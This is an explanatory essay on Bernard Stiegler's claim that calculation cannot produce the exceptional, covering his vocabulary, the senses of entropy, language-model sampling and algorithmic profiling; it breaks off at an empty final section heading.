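# Bernard Stiegler's argument that calculation cannot produce the exceptional

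## What is the argument, and who made it?

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. In the last years of his life he argued that computers, however fast, cannot think in the full sense, because thinking produces turns in a new direction that nobody could have deduced or predicted from past data. He called these turns bifurcations. By calculation he meant any processing by formal rules or statistics, whether by a person, a market or a machine, and in his view it deals with what is probable. On this view, a society that lets calculation make its decisions would gradually lose the improbable events from which its new knowledge comes, and more computing power would not make up for the loss.

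Stiegler came to philosophy while in prison for armed robbery, as his English translator, Daniel Ross, recounts in the introduction to Stiegler's *The Neganthropocene* (2018). Cut off from the ordinary world, with limited access even to books, Stiegler used his cell as a sort of laboratory and asked what a mind lives in, as a fish lives in water without noticing it. He first thought the answer was language, but settled on something older, the tools, marks and other made things in which people store what they have learned. These became the subject of *Technics and Time*, whose first volume appeared in 1994. Ross dates a second turn in Stiegler's thinking to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which he wrote directly about politics and economics. A third came around 2014, when he began to describe the troubles of industrial society as a growth of entropy, a term he took from physics and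 used broadly to mean the loss of order and difference.

The argument about calculation belongs to this last phase. *Automatic Society* (2015) deals with automation and the future of work. *The Neganthropocene* collects essays and lectures, the first from November 2014. Between 2016 and 2019 Stiegler gave a yearly seminar in China, which Ross edited and translated as *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020). His most direct treatment of artificial intelligence is a short lecture he gave in Shanghai on 23 November 2018 (Stiegler, 2018). His last book, *Bifurcate: 'There Is No Alternative'*, came out in French in 2020 and in English in 2021. He edited it with the Internation Collective, some fifty scientists, lawyers, artists and others who wanted an economics that counts entropy as a cost. He died in August 2020 and left further work with the group unfinished, as Bishop (2022) recounts in *Bernard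 Stiegler and the Internation Project*.

### The vocabulary

Stiegler often digressed in his lectures and coined many words, so a reader has to piece his argument together from widely separated passages. The argument depends mainly on five terms.

Exosomatization is the making of organs outside the body. The idea comes from Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and biologist, who wrote in 1945 that human evolution had taken a new path through artificial aids. A kitchen knife does work for which other animals grow teeth, but people can pass a knife to one another. A cat has the reflexes to use its claws, but human biology doesn't determine who should use a knife or for what, so people need knowledge and institutions to decide. Lotka, writing at the end of the Second World War, feared that these "adjustors" had fallen far behind the instruments they were supposed to govern. Stiegler generalizes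 this fear, arguing that new devices now arrive faster than anyone learns to live with them.

Stiegler calls memory stored in an object "tertiary retention". The term builds on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who distinguished two kinds of memory in the experience of time. Primary retention holds on to what has just passed, which is how someone listening to a lecture hears words and sentences rather than separate syllables. Secondary retention is what the listener can recall the next day. Stiegler adds that a person's past memories shape what they retain from a new experience, so people with different pasts hear the same lecture differently. His everyday example of tertiary retention is the notes his students were taking as he spoke. Notes outlast the lecture, other people can read them, and their author may read them differently a week later.

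A protention is an expectation, a desire, or anything else in the mind directed toward the future. Someone who hears most of a familiar tune, for example, already expects the last note. Stiegler writes the connection between memory and expectation as A = R3 (R/P), in which attention (A) is an arrangement of memories (R) and expectations (P), and recorded memory (R3) conditions that arrangement. The formula is only shorthand for the claim that whoever controls the records influences what people expect. When a phone offers to finish a sentence, it presents the writer with an expectation when they might have been about to form a different one.

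Pharmakon is the Greek word for a drug, which may be a remedy or a poison. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing, which is supposed to aid memory, will make people forgetful. Stiegler thinks that every technique always has this double character. One of his examples is the car, which people built to move about more easily and which now holds them up in traffic. He reads Marx in the same way. When the weaver's skill passes into the loom, the weaver loses it, and Stiegler calls any such loss of knowledge to a machine proletarianization. In his account, factories took over the knowledge of how to make things, mass media and marketing took over the knowledge of how to live, and digital systems are now taking over theoretical knowledge.

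The last term, noesis (adjective noetic), means thinking in the full sense. In the Shanghai lecture Stiegler discusses the squirrel, which can remember where it put several thousand acorns. He grants that this is cognition but denies that it is knowledge, because nothing passes into a shared store outside the animal. Unlike the squirrel, a cook who writes a change in the margin of a family recipe leaves it for the next cook to start from. Noesis therefore needs artefacts, and Stiegler says that "all noetic intelligence is artificial". He objects to artificial intelligence because it calculates, not because it is artificial, and he draws on Aristotle and Kant for the view that thinking does more than calculate.

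### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the argument has three premises and two conclusions. Some of them Stiegler states; others a reader has to supply.

1. Calculation works on probabilities drawn from the past. This is a reconstruction. The wording closest to it is Ross's, on page 28 of *The Neganthropocene*, where he describes "very powerful probability-based algorithms" that go through masses of data in order to predict, first of all, what will make users click. Stiegler's own account of big data, on page 24 of the *Nanjing Lectures*, dwells on its scale and speed and leaves the statistics unspoken.

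2. Systems built on calculation steer behaviour toward the probable. Stiegler states the steering. On page 33 of the *Nanjing Lectures* he describes a loop in which people produce data, the network processes the data almost at once, and the results act back on their memories, their expectations and finally their conduct. On pages 46 to 48 of *The Neganthropocene* he adds that user profiling and auto-completion supply "prefabricated" protentions before a person has formed any. He puts a number on the head start: signals run along optical fibre at about 200 million metres per second and along nerves at about 50, a ratio of four million. (That compares cables with nerves, and says little about how long it takes to have a thought.) The words "toward the probable" are an inference. They follow if the system offers each person whatever its records make most likely.

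3. New knowledge comes from improbable bifurcations. This one is explicit, several times over. A bifurcation is "improbable because not calculable", Stiegler says on page 35 of the *Nanjing Lectures*. On page 293 the improbable is what nobody could deduce from the earlier states of a system, and on page 294 knowledge is what brings bifurcations about. He means knowledge of every sort there, and mentions contests between football teams beside the dispute between Einstein and Bohr. Page 41 of *The Neganthropocene* describes thinking itself as a power to cause bifurcations by breaking up routines and changing the rules.

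4. So calculation cannot supply new knowledge and, if it rules unchecked, destroys it. Both halves are explicit in the Shanghai lecture. Near its end Stiegler says that the kind of bifurcation he hopes for "exceeds all calculation", and that calculation, once it becomes general, destroys locality, meaning the bounded places and groups that keep their differences from their surroundings. Earlier in the lecture he defines artificial stupidity as something that speeds up entropy by destroying knowledge, and adds that only knowledge can produce a bifurcation for the better.

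5. So nobody can scale thinking up by adding computing power. This conclusion is again a reconstruction, and the nearest text is page 60 of the *Nanjing Lectures*. Stiegler contrasts the speed of digital automata, which approaches that of light, with the "infinite speed" of thought. Taken as physics the phrase is nonsense. What he seems to mean is that a thinker leaves the established circuit, and that a faster trip round the circuit gets no closer to leaving it. If so, a computer a thousand times as fast would be a thousand times as good at something else.

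The fourth line follows directly from the third premise because Stiegler explains "improbable" as "not calculable". If new knowledge is improbable in this sense, calculation cannot supply it. This would not follow from the ordinary sense of the word, since a program that draws lottery numbers produces a result with a tiny probability every time it runs. The argument therefore depends on whether new knowledge really is beyond the reach of calculation, and in the passages just cited Stiegler asserts this more than he argues for it.

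### Two claims in one

Stiegler tends not to separate two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim, which he makes at the end of the Shanghai lecture, is that no calculation, on any machine, can ever produce the exceptional. The social claim is that exceptions become rarer when calculation dominates, because people have less occasion to produce them and lose the ability. The foreword to *Bifurcate* is closer to the social claim. On page 16, Stiegler and his colleagues blame a particular economic order, the data economy, for reducing everything to market calculation and so leaving no room for the incalculable. This is their name for what calculation cannot reach, and they say it is the source of every bifurcation, good or bad.

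On page 35 of the *Nanjing Lectures*, Stiegler writes that systems of computation are "structurally entropic", which he glosses as toxic. In the next sentence he says that any product of exosomatization opens both toxic and beneficial possibilities. A computer is such a product, so either it is an exception to his own doctrine of the pharmakon, or its harm depends on how people use it and "structurally" is too strong a word. Two years later, in Shanghai, he took the milder view, saying it would be "entirely possible" to use the analytical powers of algorithms to hold off entropy, given different data structures and a different measure of economic value. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that computation is inherently toxic, but it is compatible with the strong claim that calculation cannot produce the exceptional, since a machine could help people to think without doing any thinking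 itself.

Neither claim implies the other. A machine might make real discoveries and still leave its users more alike, if millions of them took its first suggestion. Or it might never produce a new idea and still do no harm, because it took over dull work and left people more time for their own ideas. A single computed result that counts as an exception in Stiegler's sense would refute the strong claim, though people could disagree about what qualifies. The social claim is a matter of degree, and testing it requires comparing what people write, choose and invent with and without the machines.

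One of Stiegler's examples shows how easily the claims can be confused. IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in music and acoustics, made software that produced only perfectly right notes, for instance in the Queen of the Night's aria from Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Stiegler calls the result unbearable and concludes that music needs faults and accidents. He may be right, but a programmer can add faults, by rule or at random. The example is therefore evidence against a badly chosen target, and what a calculation with a better one might do remains an open question.

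### The machines he had in view

Stiegler was mostly thinking of platforms. In Shanghai he distinguished the artificial intelligence of his day from the project that Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and others launched at Dartmouth College in the 1950s to make machines reason. He said the technology that had arrived instead was "reticular", meaning that it ran through a network of three and a half billion people and managed their behaviour by processing the traces they left. He called these traces digital pheromones, after the scents that ants leave for other ants to follow, and recalled that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had feared such technology might lead to a fascist state modelled on the ant heap. Search engines, social networks and automated trading fit this description well.

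His other target was the 2008 article "The End of Theory", in which Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued that with enough data researchers could rely on correlations and do without hypotheses. Stiegler returns to it repeatedly in the 2016 lectures. He thought Anderson was describing a real loss of theoretical knowledge to machines and was wrong only in calling it inevitable. Stiegler touches only briefly on early deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. On page 26 he names AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, alongside big data as a case in which digital technology reproduces the analytical work of the understanding, but he does not discuss how it learned or played.

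Stiegler died more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so anyone who applies his argument to what people now call AI is extending it. Whether the argument extends to these systems depends on how they work.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is first trained on a task much like auto-completion. Engineers split an enormous quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network is in effect a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by lowering −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. Over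 trillions of tokens, the network learns spelling and grammar, then facts, then a good deal about how people argue. To write, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature, T, controls the draw. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a low temperature nearly always selects the most probable token and a higher one gives less probable tokens a better chance. Reinforcement learning usually follows this first training. The model writes whole answers, which are scored by a person, by a second network trained to imitate people's ratings, or by a program that checks whether the code runs or the proof holds. Further training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable and those that led to low scores less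 probable. The model's probabilities then reflect which of its own attempts succeeded as well as what people had already written, so "probabilities drawn from the past" describes such a model less well than it described an advertising system in 2016.

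## What does entropy mean when it is said of computation?

Stiegler calls computation entropic because he thinks it replaces improbable things with probable ones. The word entropy comes from the theory of heat engines, but since the nineteenth century physicists, engineers and biologists have given it and its opposites several meanings. A program that narrows what people write raises entropy in some of these senses and lowers it in others. Stiegler devoted the fifth lecture of his 2019 seminar in the *Nanjing Lectures* to this history.

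### Heat, molecules and coins

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius named the quantity in 1865. When an amount of heat Q enters a body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy rises by Q/T, and when heat leaves, it falls by the same rule. Suppose 1,200 joules pass from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300. The hot body loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy, the cold one gains 4, and the total goes up by 1. Heat flowing the other way would bring the total down, which never happens unaided. The second law of thermodynamics makes this general: the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, never falls. The energy is all still there afterwards, but less of it can drive an engine. Hence, as Montévil (2021), in *Entropies and the Anthropocene crisis*, points out, nobody strictly speaking consumes energy. People produce entropy. (Maël Montévil is a theoretical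 biologist who worked with Stiegler and has tried to give his vocabulary a firmer scientific footing.)

In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann explained the law by counting the microscopic arrangements that fit a system's visible state. His formula for entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of those arrangements and k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If four coins are tossed and the visible state is the number of heads, one arrangement gives four heads and six give two, so two heads will come up six times as often as four. The imbalance grows with the number of coins. When Montévil simulated runs of 10,000 throws, the share of heads kept landing between 0.49 and 0.51. A gas has far more molecules than that. All the air in a room could gather in one corner, but so few arrangements put it there that this practically never happens.

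When entropy rises, a system passes from less probable visible states to more probable ones. Stiegler, Montévil, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and two biologists describe it this way on page 47 of *Bifurcate*, using the example of a drop of ink in water. Once the ink has spread evenly, the improbable starting state is gone, along with any record of where the drop went in. Stiegler's complaint about calculation sounds very much like this law, the second law of thermodynamics.

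### Living things and negative entropy

A living animal doesn't spread out evenly like ink. *Entropy and the City* (2024), a review of how the concept spread into urban research, recounts that Boltzmann had already described life as a struggle against entropy. Erwin Schrödinger made the idea famous in his 1943 Dublin lectures, which became the book *What Is Life?* He said that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". This doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because the organism isn't isolated. It takes in food or sunlight, gives off heat and waste, and raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than it lowers its own. A refrigerator does the same with electricity. The physicist Léon Brillouin later shortened "negative entropy" to "negentropy".

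On page 305 of the lectures, Stiegler accepts the physicists' objection that nothing has negative entropy in the strict sense. He says the term describes a local and temporary holding off of entropy. He connects this with *différance*, a word the philosopher Jacques Derrida made from a French verb meaning both to put off and to differ. An organism puts off its decay in time by differing in space, through separate organs and a boundary between inside and outside. This is the source of Stiegler's emphasis on locality. Order of this kind always exists in a particular place and depends on that place remaining different from its surroundings.

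### Shannon's measure

In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, needed to know how much a telephone line or telegraph cable must carry. He measured the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit and a one-in-eight event a surprise of 3. The average surprise over all the possible outcomes is the entropy of the source:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

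By Shannon's formula, four equally likely messages have an entropy of 2 bits, and a message known in advance has an entropy of 0. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had written the entropy of a physical system in almost the same form, S = −k Σ p ln p. Gibbs's probabilities are those of the positions and motions of molecules, while Shannon's can be those of anything, such as letters or lottery numbers. Montévil distinguishes the two cases by the constant k, which ties a count of arrangements to heat and temperature. Where k is missing, he says, the resemblance to thermodynamics is an analogy.

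Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. Stiegler and his co-authors illustrate this on page 48 of *Bifurcate* with the string "qqqq". About one letter in a thousand in English is a q, so each q carries about ten bits of surprise if we treat the letters as independent, and a row of them counts as extremely informative. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a different measure, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. By that measure, a row of q's contains very little information and a random jumble of letters contains the most. A passage by Corneille of the same length scores below the q's on Shannon's measure and below the jumble on Kolmogorov's.

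Montévil, Stiegler and colleagues conclude that neither Shannon's nor Kolmogorov's measure of information captures meaning, which is right. They also call the notion of information self-contradictory, which goes too far. Shannon measured the average information of a source and Kolmogorov the information in a single string, but for long strings from a source with known statistics, the two measures agree closely on average. In an earlier online version of the chapter, *Anthropocene, exosomatization and negentropy*, they wrongly say that a constant binary sequence has the maximum information in Shannon's sense. A source that always sends the same digit has zero entropy. The book uses the example of a rare letter instead.

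### Two signs for information

For Shannon, more entropy meant more information to send. In the same year, Norbert Wiener published a theory that counted information as the negative of entropy, because he was thinking of a message that has arrived and reduced someone's uncertainty. Wiener also held that organisms and machines can both be "locally anti-entropic", as a thermostat is when it keeps a house warm in cold weather. In 1953 Brillouin tied information to physics by arguing that an observer always uses up at least as much negentropy as they gain in information. To find out where a molecule is, for example, the observer must shine a light on it or disturb it in some other way.

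On pages 309 and 310, Stiegler complains that Shannon, Wiener and Brillouin used the same words in nearly opposite ways, that attempts to carry the words into the human sciences were "more or less disastrous", and that popular writers then made things worse. The mathematician René Thom attacked the loose talk in a 1980 article, and interest in the subject then fell away. Stiegler calls this retreat a denial. Industrial societies run on heat engines and wear out their surroundings, and he thought philosophy and economics, not just physics, had to take that into account.

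On page 317, Stiegler mistakenly writes that the statistics of information use an "H factor" identical to the Boltzmann constant. H varies with the probability distribution, while the Boltzmann constant, k, is a fixed number measured in joules per kelvin. If the probabilities describe the arrangements of a physical system, k converts H into thermodynamic entropy: S = (k ln 2) H, so one bit corresponds to about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. (Boltzmann used the letter H for a related quantity in an earlier theorem, which may be where the mix-up began.) People can calculate with information whether or not H equals k, so the error doesn't affect that part of Stiegler's point. But it wrongly implies that the second law applies to anything measured in bits. A distribution over words can spread out or narrow, and no law of physics favors either direction.

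### Anti-entropy

Low entropy is a poor description of what makes something alive. *Bifurcate* gives the example of a great glaciation, which would lower the Earth's entropy and kill nearly everything on it (p. 53). The chapter also points out that cells need some processes that raise entropy, such as the diffusion that carries a substance from where a cell makes it to where the cell can use it. Montévil adds that a tumour makes a tissue more complex in form while making it less organized. Entropy also grows in proportion to the amount of matter, but a change to a single letter of DNA, which involves very little matter, can decide whether an organism lives.

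Bailly and Longo (2008), in *Biological Organization and Negative Entropy*, therefore returned to the debate Schrödinger had started, and a year later they introduced a separate quantity, anti-entropy, for biological organization. Buiatti and Longo (2011) explain in *Randomness and Multi-level Interactions in Biology* that equal amounts of entropy and negentropy add up to zero, whereas anti-entropy exists alongside the entropy that every living thing keeps producing, and the two never cancel. Bailly and Longo confine anti-entropy to what they call extended criticality. In physics, a material passes through a critical transition at a precise value of temperature or pressure. They suggest that an organism stays in a comparable condition throughout its life, with all its parts strongly correlated.

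Montévil's later version is easier to apply. He begins with constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it, as blood vessels channel blood. In an organism, constraints maintain one another in a circle, so that A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A feature counts towards anti-entropy if it helps to maintain such a circle, is the specific result of a history, and could not do its job without that specificity. One of his cases is a published computer model of plants and pollinators, in which evolution has matched the plants' flowering seasons to the insects' active seasons. When the climate warms, the seasons shift by different amounts, because some species respond to temperature and others to the length of the day. The seasons become more random relative to one another, and some of the insects in the model starve. Montévil calls this a loss of anti-entropy.

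He uses a separate term, second-order disruption, for damage to the capacity to produce anything new that works. For example, when roads or farms split an animal population into small groups, each group may have too little genetic variety left for natural selection to act on. This is the biological idea closest to Stiegler's fear about thinking, since both men worry about losing a capacity as well as what it has already produced.

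### Anthropy and its opposites

By Bailly and Longo's definition, only living things have anti-entropy. Computers have none, but neither do libraries, languages or universities, so Stiegler needed further terms for human affairs. He called the entropy that human activity produces *anthropy*, from the Greek for human being. In French, the word sounds the same as "entropy". He was answering Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had suggested in *Tristes Tropiques* that anthropology should call itself "entropology", since it studies how human societies break down the order they find. Stiegler thought this was incomplete, because people also build up knowledge and institutions that resist the process. He called this resistance *neganthropy* and its study *neganthropology*.

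He draws a finer distinction on page 309, between neganthropy and anti-anthropy. Neganthropy, as an institution, can become an empty form and work against its purpose. Anti-anthropy is the occasional act through which an institution actually works against anthropy. A university with its timetable and examinations would be an example of neganthropy, and a student there understanding something for the first time would be an example of anti-anthropy. Stiegler gave this distinction more weight late in his life. In a text published as part of Biennale Warszawa's *The "question concerning technology" and the ordeal of truth*, he says that for thinking beings, the question of anti-entropy has to become one of anti-anthropy.

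None of these three terms has a formula or a unit. Anne Alombert, a French philosopher who works on Stiegler, has put them in some order. Her article *A Conceptual History of Entropies from a Stieglerian Point of View* (*Technophany*, 2024) proposes a cross-disciplinary framework for what Stiegler called the Entropocene, his name for the present age as one of rising entropy. A related article, *Entropie, ecologie, economie nell'era 'Entropocene'*, distinguishes thermodynamic, biological, and informational or psycho-social levels, and matches the crisis to the environmental, mental and social ecologies that the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari had described. Separating the levels is better than speaking of entropy in general, but it leaves open whether anything that holds on one level also holds on the next. In *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), a section whose title describes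 digital disruption as a production of entropy opens with the physics of broken vases and the arrow of time, which shows how quickly a reader can go from one level to another.

### The wrong sign

A language model choosing the next word might give four candidates the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The Shannon entropy of this choice is about 1.74 bits. Lowering the temperature from its normal setting of 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. The entropy falls to about 1.19 bits. If the model always took the most likely word, the entropy would be zero.

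This is the kind of narrowing that Stiegler calls entropic. On page 323 he describes how search engines and auto-completion work from averages and reduce the variety of language. Yet they lower entropy in the only sense that applies directly to a choice among words. Raising it doesn't solve the problem either. At a temperature of 2, the same four words have an entropy of about 1.93 bits, and the model's writing becomes more erratic without gaining substance.

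The trouble comes from two senses of the word "probable". In Boltzmann's theory, a visible state is probable because an enormous number of arrangements produce it, so a gas that reaches its most probable state has spread out over more possibilities than before. In a language model, a next word is probable because it has a large share of the probability, so a program that keeps choosing such words has fewer possibilities than before. Both move toward what is probable, but the gas's entropy rises and the program's falls. The formula for temperature in a language model comes from Boltzmann's physics, and in both cases a lower temperature means less entropy, so a model that always takes the most likely word is more like the frozen Earth of *Bifurcate* than like ink in water.

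Montévil has the same difficulty, though he is more cautious. He used Google Translate to translate a recipe for beef bourguignon from English into Japanese and back, and the instruction to brown the onion came back as one to burn it. On page 2466 he writes that statistical translations maximize entropy "at least in a conceptual sense", because they are the most probable output given a database of earlier translations. But choosing the most probable output minimizes the entropy of the choice. The example is also a poor guide to current language models, which translate far better than that system did. His underlying point doesn't depend on whether entropy is maximized or minimized. A good translator sometimes has to depart from the usual rendering, or even leave a word untranslated, so that a cook in another country can make the dish.

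### Four towns

One can repair the claim by measuring something else. What follows is a reconstruction that Stiegler himself never wrote down. Imagine four towns of equal size, each with its own dish. Pick an inhabitant at random, and the dish on their table is worth 2 bits of surprise. Learn which town they live in, and no surprise remains. The town and the dish therefore share 2 bits of what information theorists call mutual information:

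I = H(dish) − H(dish, given the town)

There are two quite different ways to destroy it. A trader could carry all four dishes to every town until people everywhere ate each equally often, or a restaurant chain could replace all four with a single dish.

| What people eat | Entropy of dishes overall (bits) | Entropy within a town (bits) | Mutual information of town and dish (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
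| Each town has its own dish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each town eats its own dish 70% of the time and each of the others 10% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| All four dishes, mixed evenly everywhere | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One dish everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mixing the dishes evenly across towns raises the entropy within each town and is the closer parallel to ink in water. Imposing one dish lowers the entropy overall, as squaring the probabilities did. Both reduce the mutual information between dish and town to zero, since after either change you can't tell anything about where a plate of food came from by looking at it. Stiegler mourns the loss of this difference between localities, which can happen whether entropy rises or falls.

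Stiegler's own examples fit. On page 323 he describes variety in language, both in the idiom of a group and in the idiolect of a single speaker. Here speakers correspond to the towns and turns of phrase to the dishes, and he fears that nobody will be able to tell from a sentence who wrote it. Montévil's insects also fit, because their seasonal timing no longer matches that of the flowers.

Mutual information is an incomplete measure, however. If a decree gave each town the next town's dish, the mutual information would still be 2 bits, even though no cook would know how to make the new dish. Montévil's demand for a history and a function rules this case out, but mutual information alone does not. Mutual information is also symmetrical. If a video service showed every user something different, the mutual information between users and films would rise by the same amount whether the difference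 came from the users or the service. Stiegler would insist on knowing which, since he writes of "pseudo-personalized models" (p. 316). Finally, mutual information measures only differences that already exist. If one of the towns replaced its dish with a newly invented one, the figure would stay at 2 bits. A measure of lost locality is therefore relevant to the social claim that exceptions become rarer where calculation dominates, but it is little help in assessing the strong claim that a calculation can never produce one.

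### Objections to the borrowing

The astrophysicist Aurélien Barrau once told Stiegler after a lecture that one of the best ways to fight entropy would be to pave the Amazon with concrete. A living forest dissipates much more energy than a slab of concrete. Montévil (2021), in *Sciences et entropocène*, reports the exchange and replies that Stiegler meant people should protect organizations that have a history, such as forests and sciences, not that they should minimize the entropy the Earth produces or could defeat entropy. Montévil argues that treating entropy as a total to be minimized leaves out the point of view of the living, but he admits that there is no theoretical consensus on how to get from the physics to the biology.

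The reply works, but if the entropy that Stiegler opposes isn't the entropy of physics, the second law gives no reason to expect it to increase. Stiegler sometimes writes as though it did, as on page 326, where he says that the rule of calculation is irrational because it "leads to entropy, which destroys life". Anyone who defends that claim has to show, from evidence about societies, that calculation disorganizes them.

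*Entropology*, a more hostile critique, denies that life opposes entropy at all. The essay first came out in the magazine *Alienist* in January 2020 and is unsigned in the Diffractions Collective's archive. Louis Armand probably wrote it, since his book on capital and technology, also called *Entropology* (Armand, 2023), covers closely related themes. The essay draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who argues that a group of atoms with a steady supply of energy and a surrounding bath of heat will often rearrange itself so as to dissipate more energy. On this view, living things came about because they are efficient at producing entropy, so the claim that life defers entropy gets the relation backwards.

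Stiegler is mistaken when he says that life accumulates energy (on page 305, for example) or, in another text, that it retains energy. The essayist rightly objects that living things have to keep eating. An adult whose weight is stable gives off as much energy as they take in, and stays alive because the energy arrives in a more usable form than it leaves. The objection has less force against Schrödinger, who said himself that an organism constantly produces entropy. Local order and faster dissipation go together in any refrigerator. The essayist also turns England's thesis into a drive that steers all of evolution toward ever greater dissipation, but physics has no such general law. Stiegler and his co-authors note in *Bifurcate* that a similar idea from the chemist Ilya Prigogine, that systems optimize their rate of entropy production, holds only in special cases.

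The essayist also accuses Stiegler of "techno-Hegelianism". For Hegel, history advances as each stage overcomes the one before it and keeps what was valuable in it. The essayist argues that Stiegler's passage from the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity transforms the Earth, to a "Neganthropocene" is another such story, with humanity again as its hero, and that it reduces Derrida's *différance* to a simple opposition between a good force and a bad one. This is fair to some of Stiegler's more exalted pages, but less fair to his account of the pharmakon, in which a remedy can always become a poison, or to the distinction on page 309, where neganthropy itself can go bad.

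Some writers closer to Stiegler have also dropped the idea that entropy is simply harmful. In *Entropy and Negativity*, Haukedal and Mylonas (2024) hold that entropy isn't the same as disorganization and can be a source of creativity locally, even though it threatens anything that has to reproduce itself. If they are right, calling a technology entropic isn't enough to show that it does harm.

### What computers do to the electricity

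Computers indisputably produce entropy in one sense, because they give off heat. Montévil remarks that a computer takes in electrical energy and disperses it as heat, much as an electric radiator does. A radiator that also did calculations would need no extra power.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of memory at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1 and the machine resets it to 0 regardless, two possible states become one. The cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum heat is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Real computers use many times more energy than this. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts and releases it all as heat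 at 300 kelvin adds about 330,000 joules per kelvin to the entropy of its surroundings every second.

This does real environmental harm, but it has no bearing on whether the machines produce anything new. A processor that runs at full power for an hour gives off the same heat whether it is searching for a proof or writing form letters. Making computers more efficient would not protect a society's differences either. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work in reversible steps, erasing nothing and giving off as little heat as one likes. If such a machine recommended the same dish to all four towns, the mutual information would still fall to zero. An office that ranks job applicants with a points table and a pencil is also calculating in Stiegler's sense, and it can make them more alike with hardly any electricity.

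## How is calculation supposed to eliminate the improbable?

Stiegler argues that calculation eliminates the improbable through repetition. Suppose Nora uses a music streaming service. The service records which songs she plays and skips, compares her records with those of other listeners, and computes a profile, in effect a list of songs with the probability that she will play each one to the end. When a song finishes, the service starts another that she is likely to play to the end, usually before she has thought about what she wants to hear. She leaves it on. The service counts this as a sign that she wanted the song and raises the probability it assigns to similar songs.

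A ready-made expectation like this is an automatic protention. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler writes that the circuits between data and behaviour form "automatically and performatively". Philosophers of language call an utterance performative if it brings about what it states, as when a chair declares a meeting open. A recommendation can work the same way, because the prediction that you will play a song is more likely to come true once the song has started.

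Stiegler (2018), in *Organology of Platform capitalism*, gives the example of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. PageRank models a reader who follows links at random, and it ranks a page high if this reader often lands on it. People then visit high-ranking pages more, and some link to them, which raises their rank further. He takes another example from Frédéric Kaplan, who has studied Google's trade in words. Advertisers bid for words, and a misspelled word is worth little to them until the search engine corrects it to one with a price.

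### Government by profile

Stiegler took much of this account from Rouvroy and Berns (2013), *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (available in English as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*). Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, and Thomas Berns build on Michel Foucault's work on how power can direct conduct without forbidding anything. They use "algorithmic governmentality" to mean a way of governing that relies on automatically collecting and analysing huge amounts of data to model, anticipate and influence in advance what people might do.

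They divide the process into three stages, which in practice run together. Companies and governments first store data without any particular purpose. The fact that Nora played a song at eleven at night means almost nothing by itself, so she gives it up without a thought. Programs then search the data for correlations without a hypothesis. Finally, the company or government applies the resulting profiles to individuals, mostly by rearranging their surroundings. A profile gives people nothing to argue with, whereas a law states beforehand what they may not do, and they can break it, stand trial and argue that it is unjust.

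In one of their examples, a traveller finds a flight from Brussels to Pisa for 180 euros, looks for something cheaper and comes back half an hour later to find the price at 230, although it is still 180 on a different computer. The airline's site has classed the traveller as someone who has to fly, and the sudden rise prompts them to buy before they have thought it over.

Rouvroy gave a more serious example at a 2014 seminar in Paris, transcribed in *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). A program estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The judge is free to ignore the estimate, but a judge who releases a prisoner rated as high-risk will take the blame for any new crime, so it is safer to follow the program. A prisoner who stays in jail then has no chance to prove the forecast wrong.

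Older statistical methods often discarded extreme cases as noise, but data mining uses them, so Rouvroy and Berns do not think that these systems pull everyone toward the average. If Nora alone among her neighbours plays Bulgarian choral music, that makes her profile more accurate. They write that the aim is to avoid the unpredictable. Even a failed recommendation does the system no harm, because the failure becomes more data. Nora's behaviour can therefore be improbable in two ways. It may be rare among listeners, or her own record may give no reason to expect it. Profiling can cater very well to rare tastes while making each person's behaviour more predictable, but Stiegler often fails to distinguish the two kinds of improbability.

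*Bernard Stiegler on Algorithmic Governmentality* (Crogan, 2019) presents Stiegler as both adopting the concept and rereading it critically. At the seminar, Rouvroy and Stiegler disagreed about what escapes the system. Rouvroy held that some things cannot be digitized, such as pity or the projects that people never carried out. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitized, and that the real question is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He had written his dissertation with digital tools and wanted machines that would help people interpret.

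### Understanding, reason and speed

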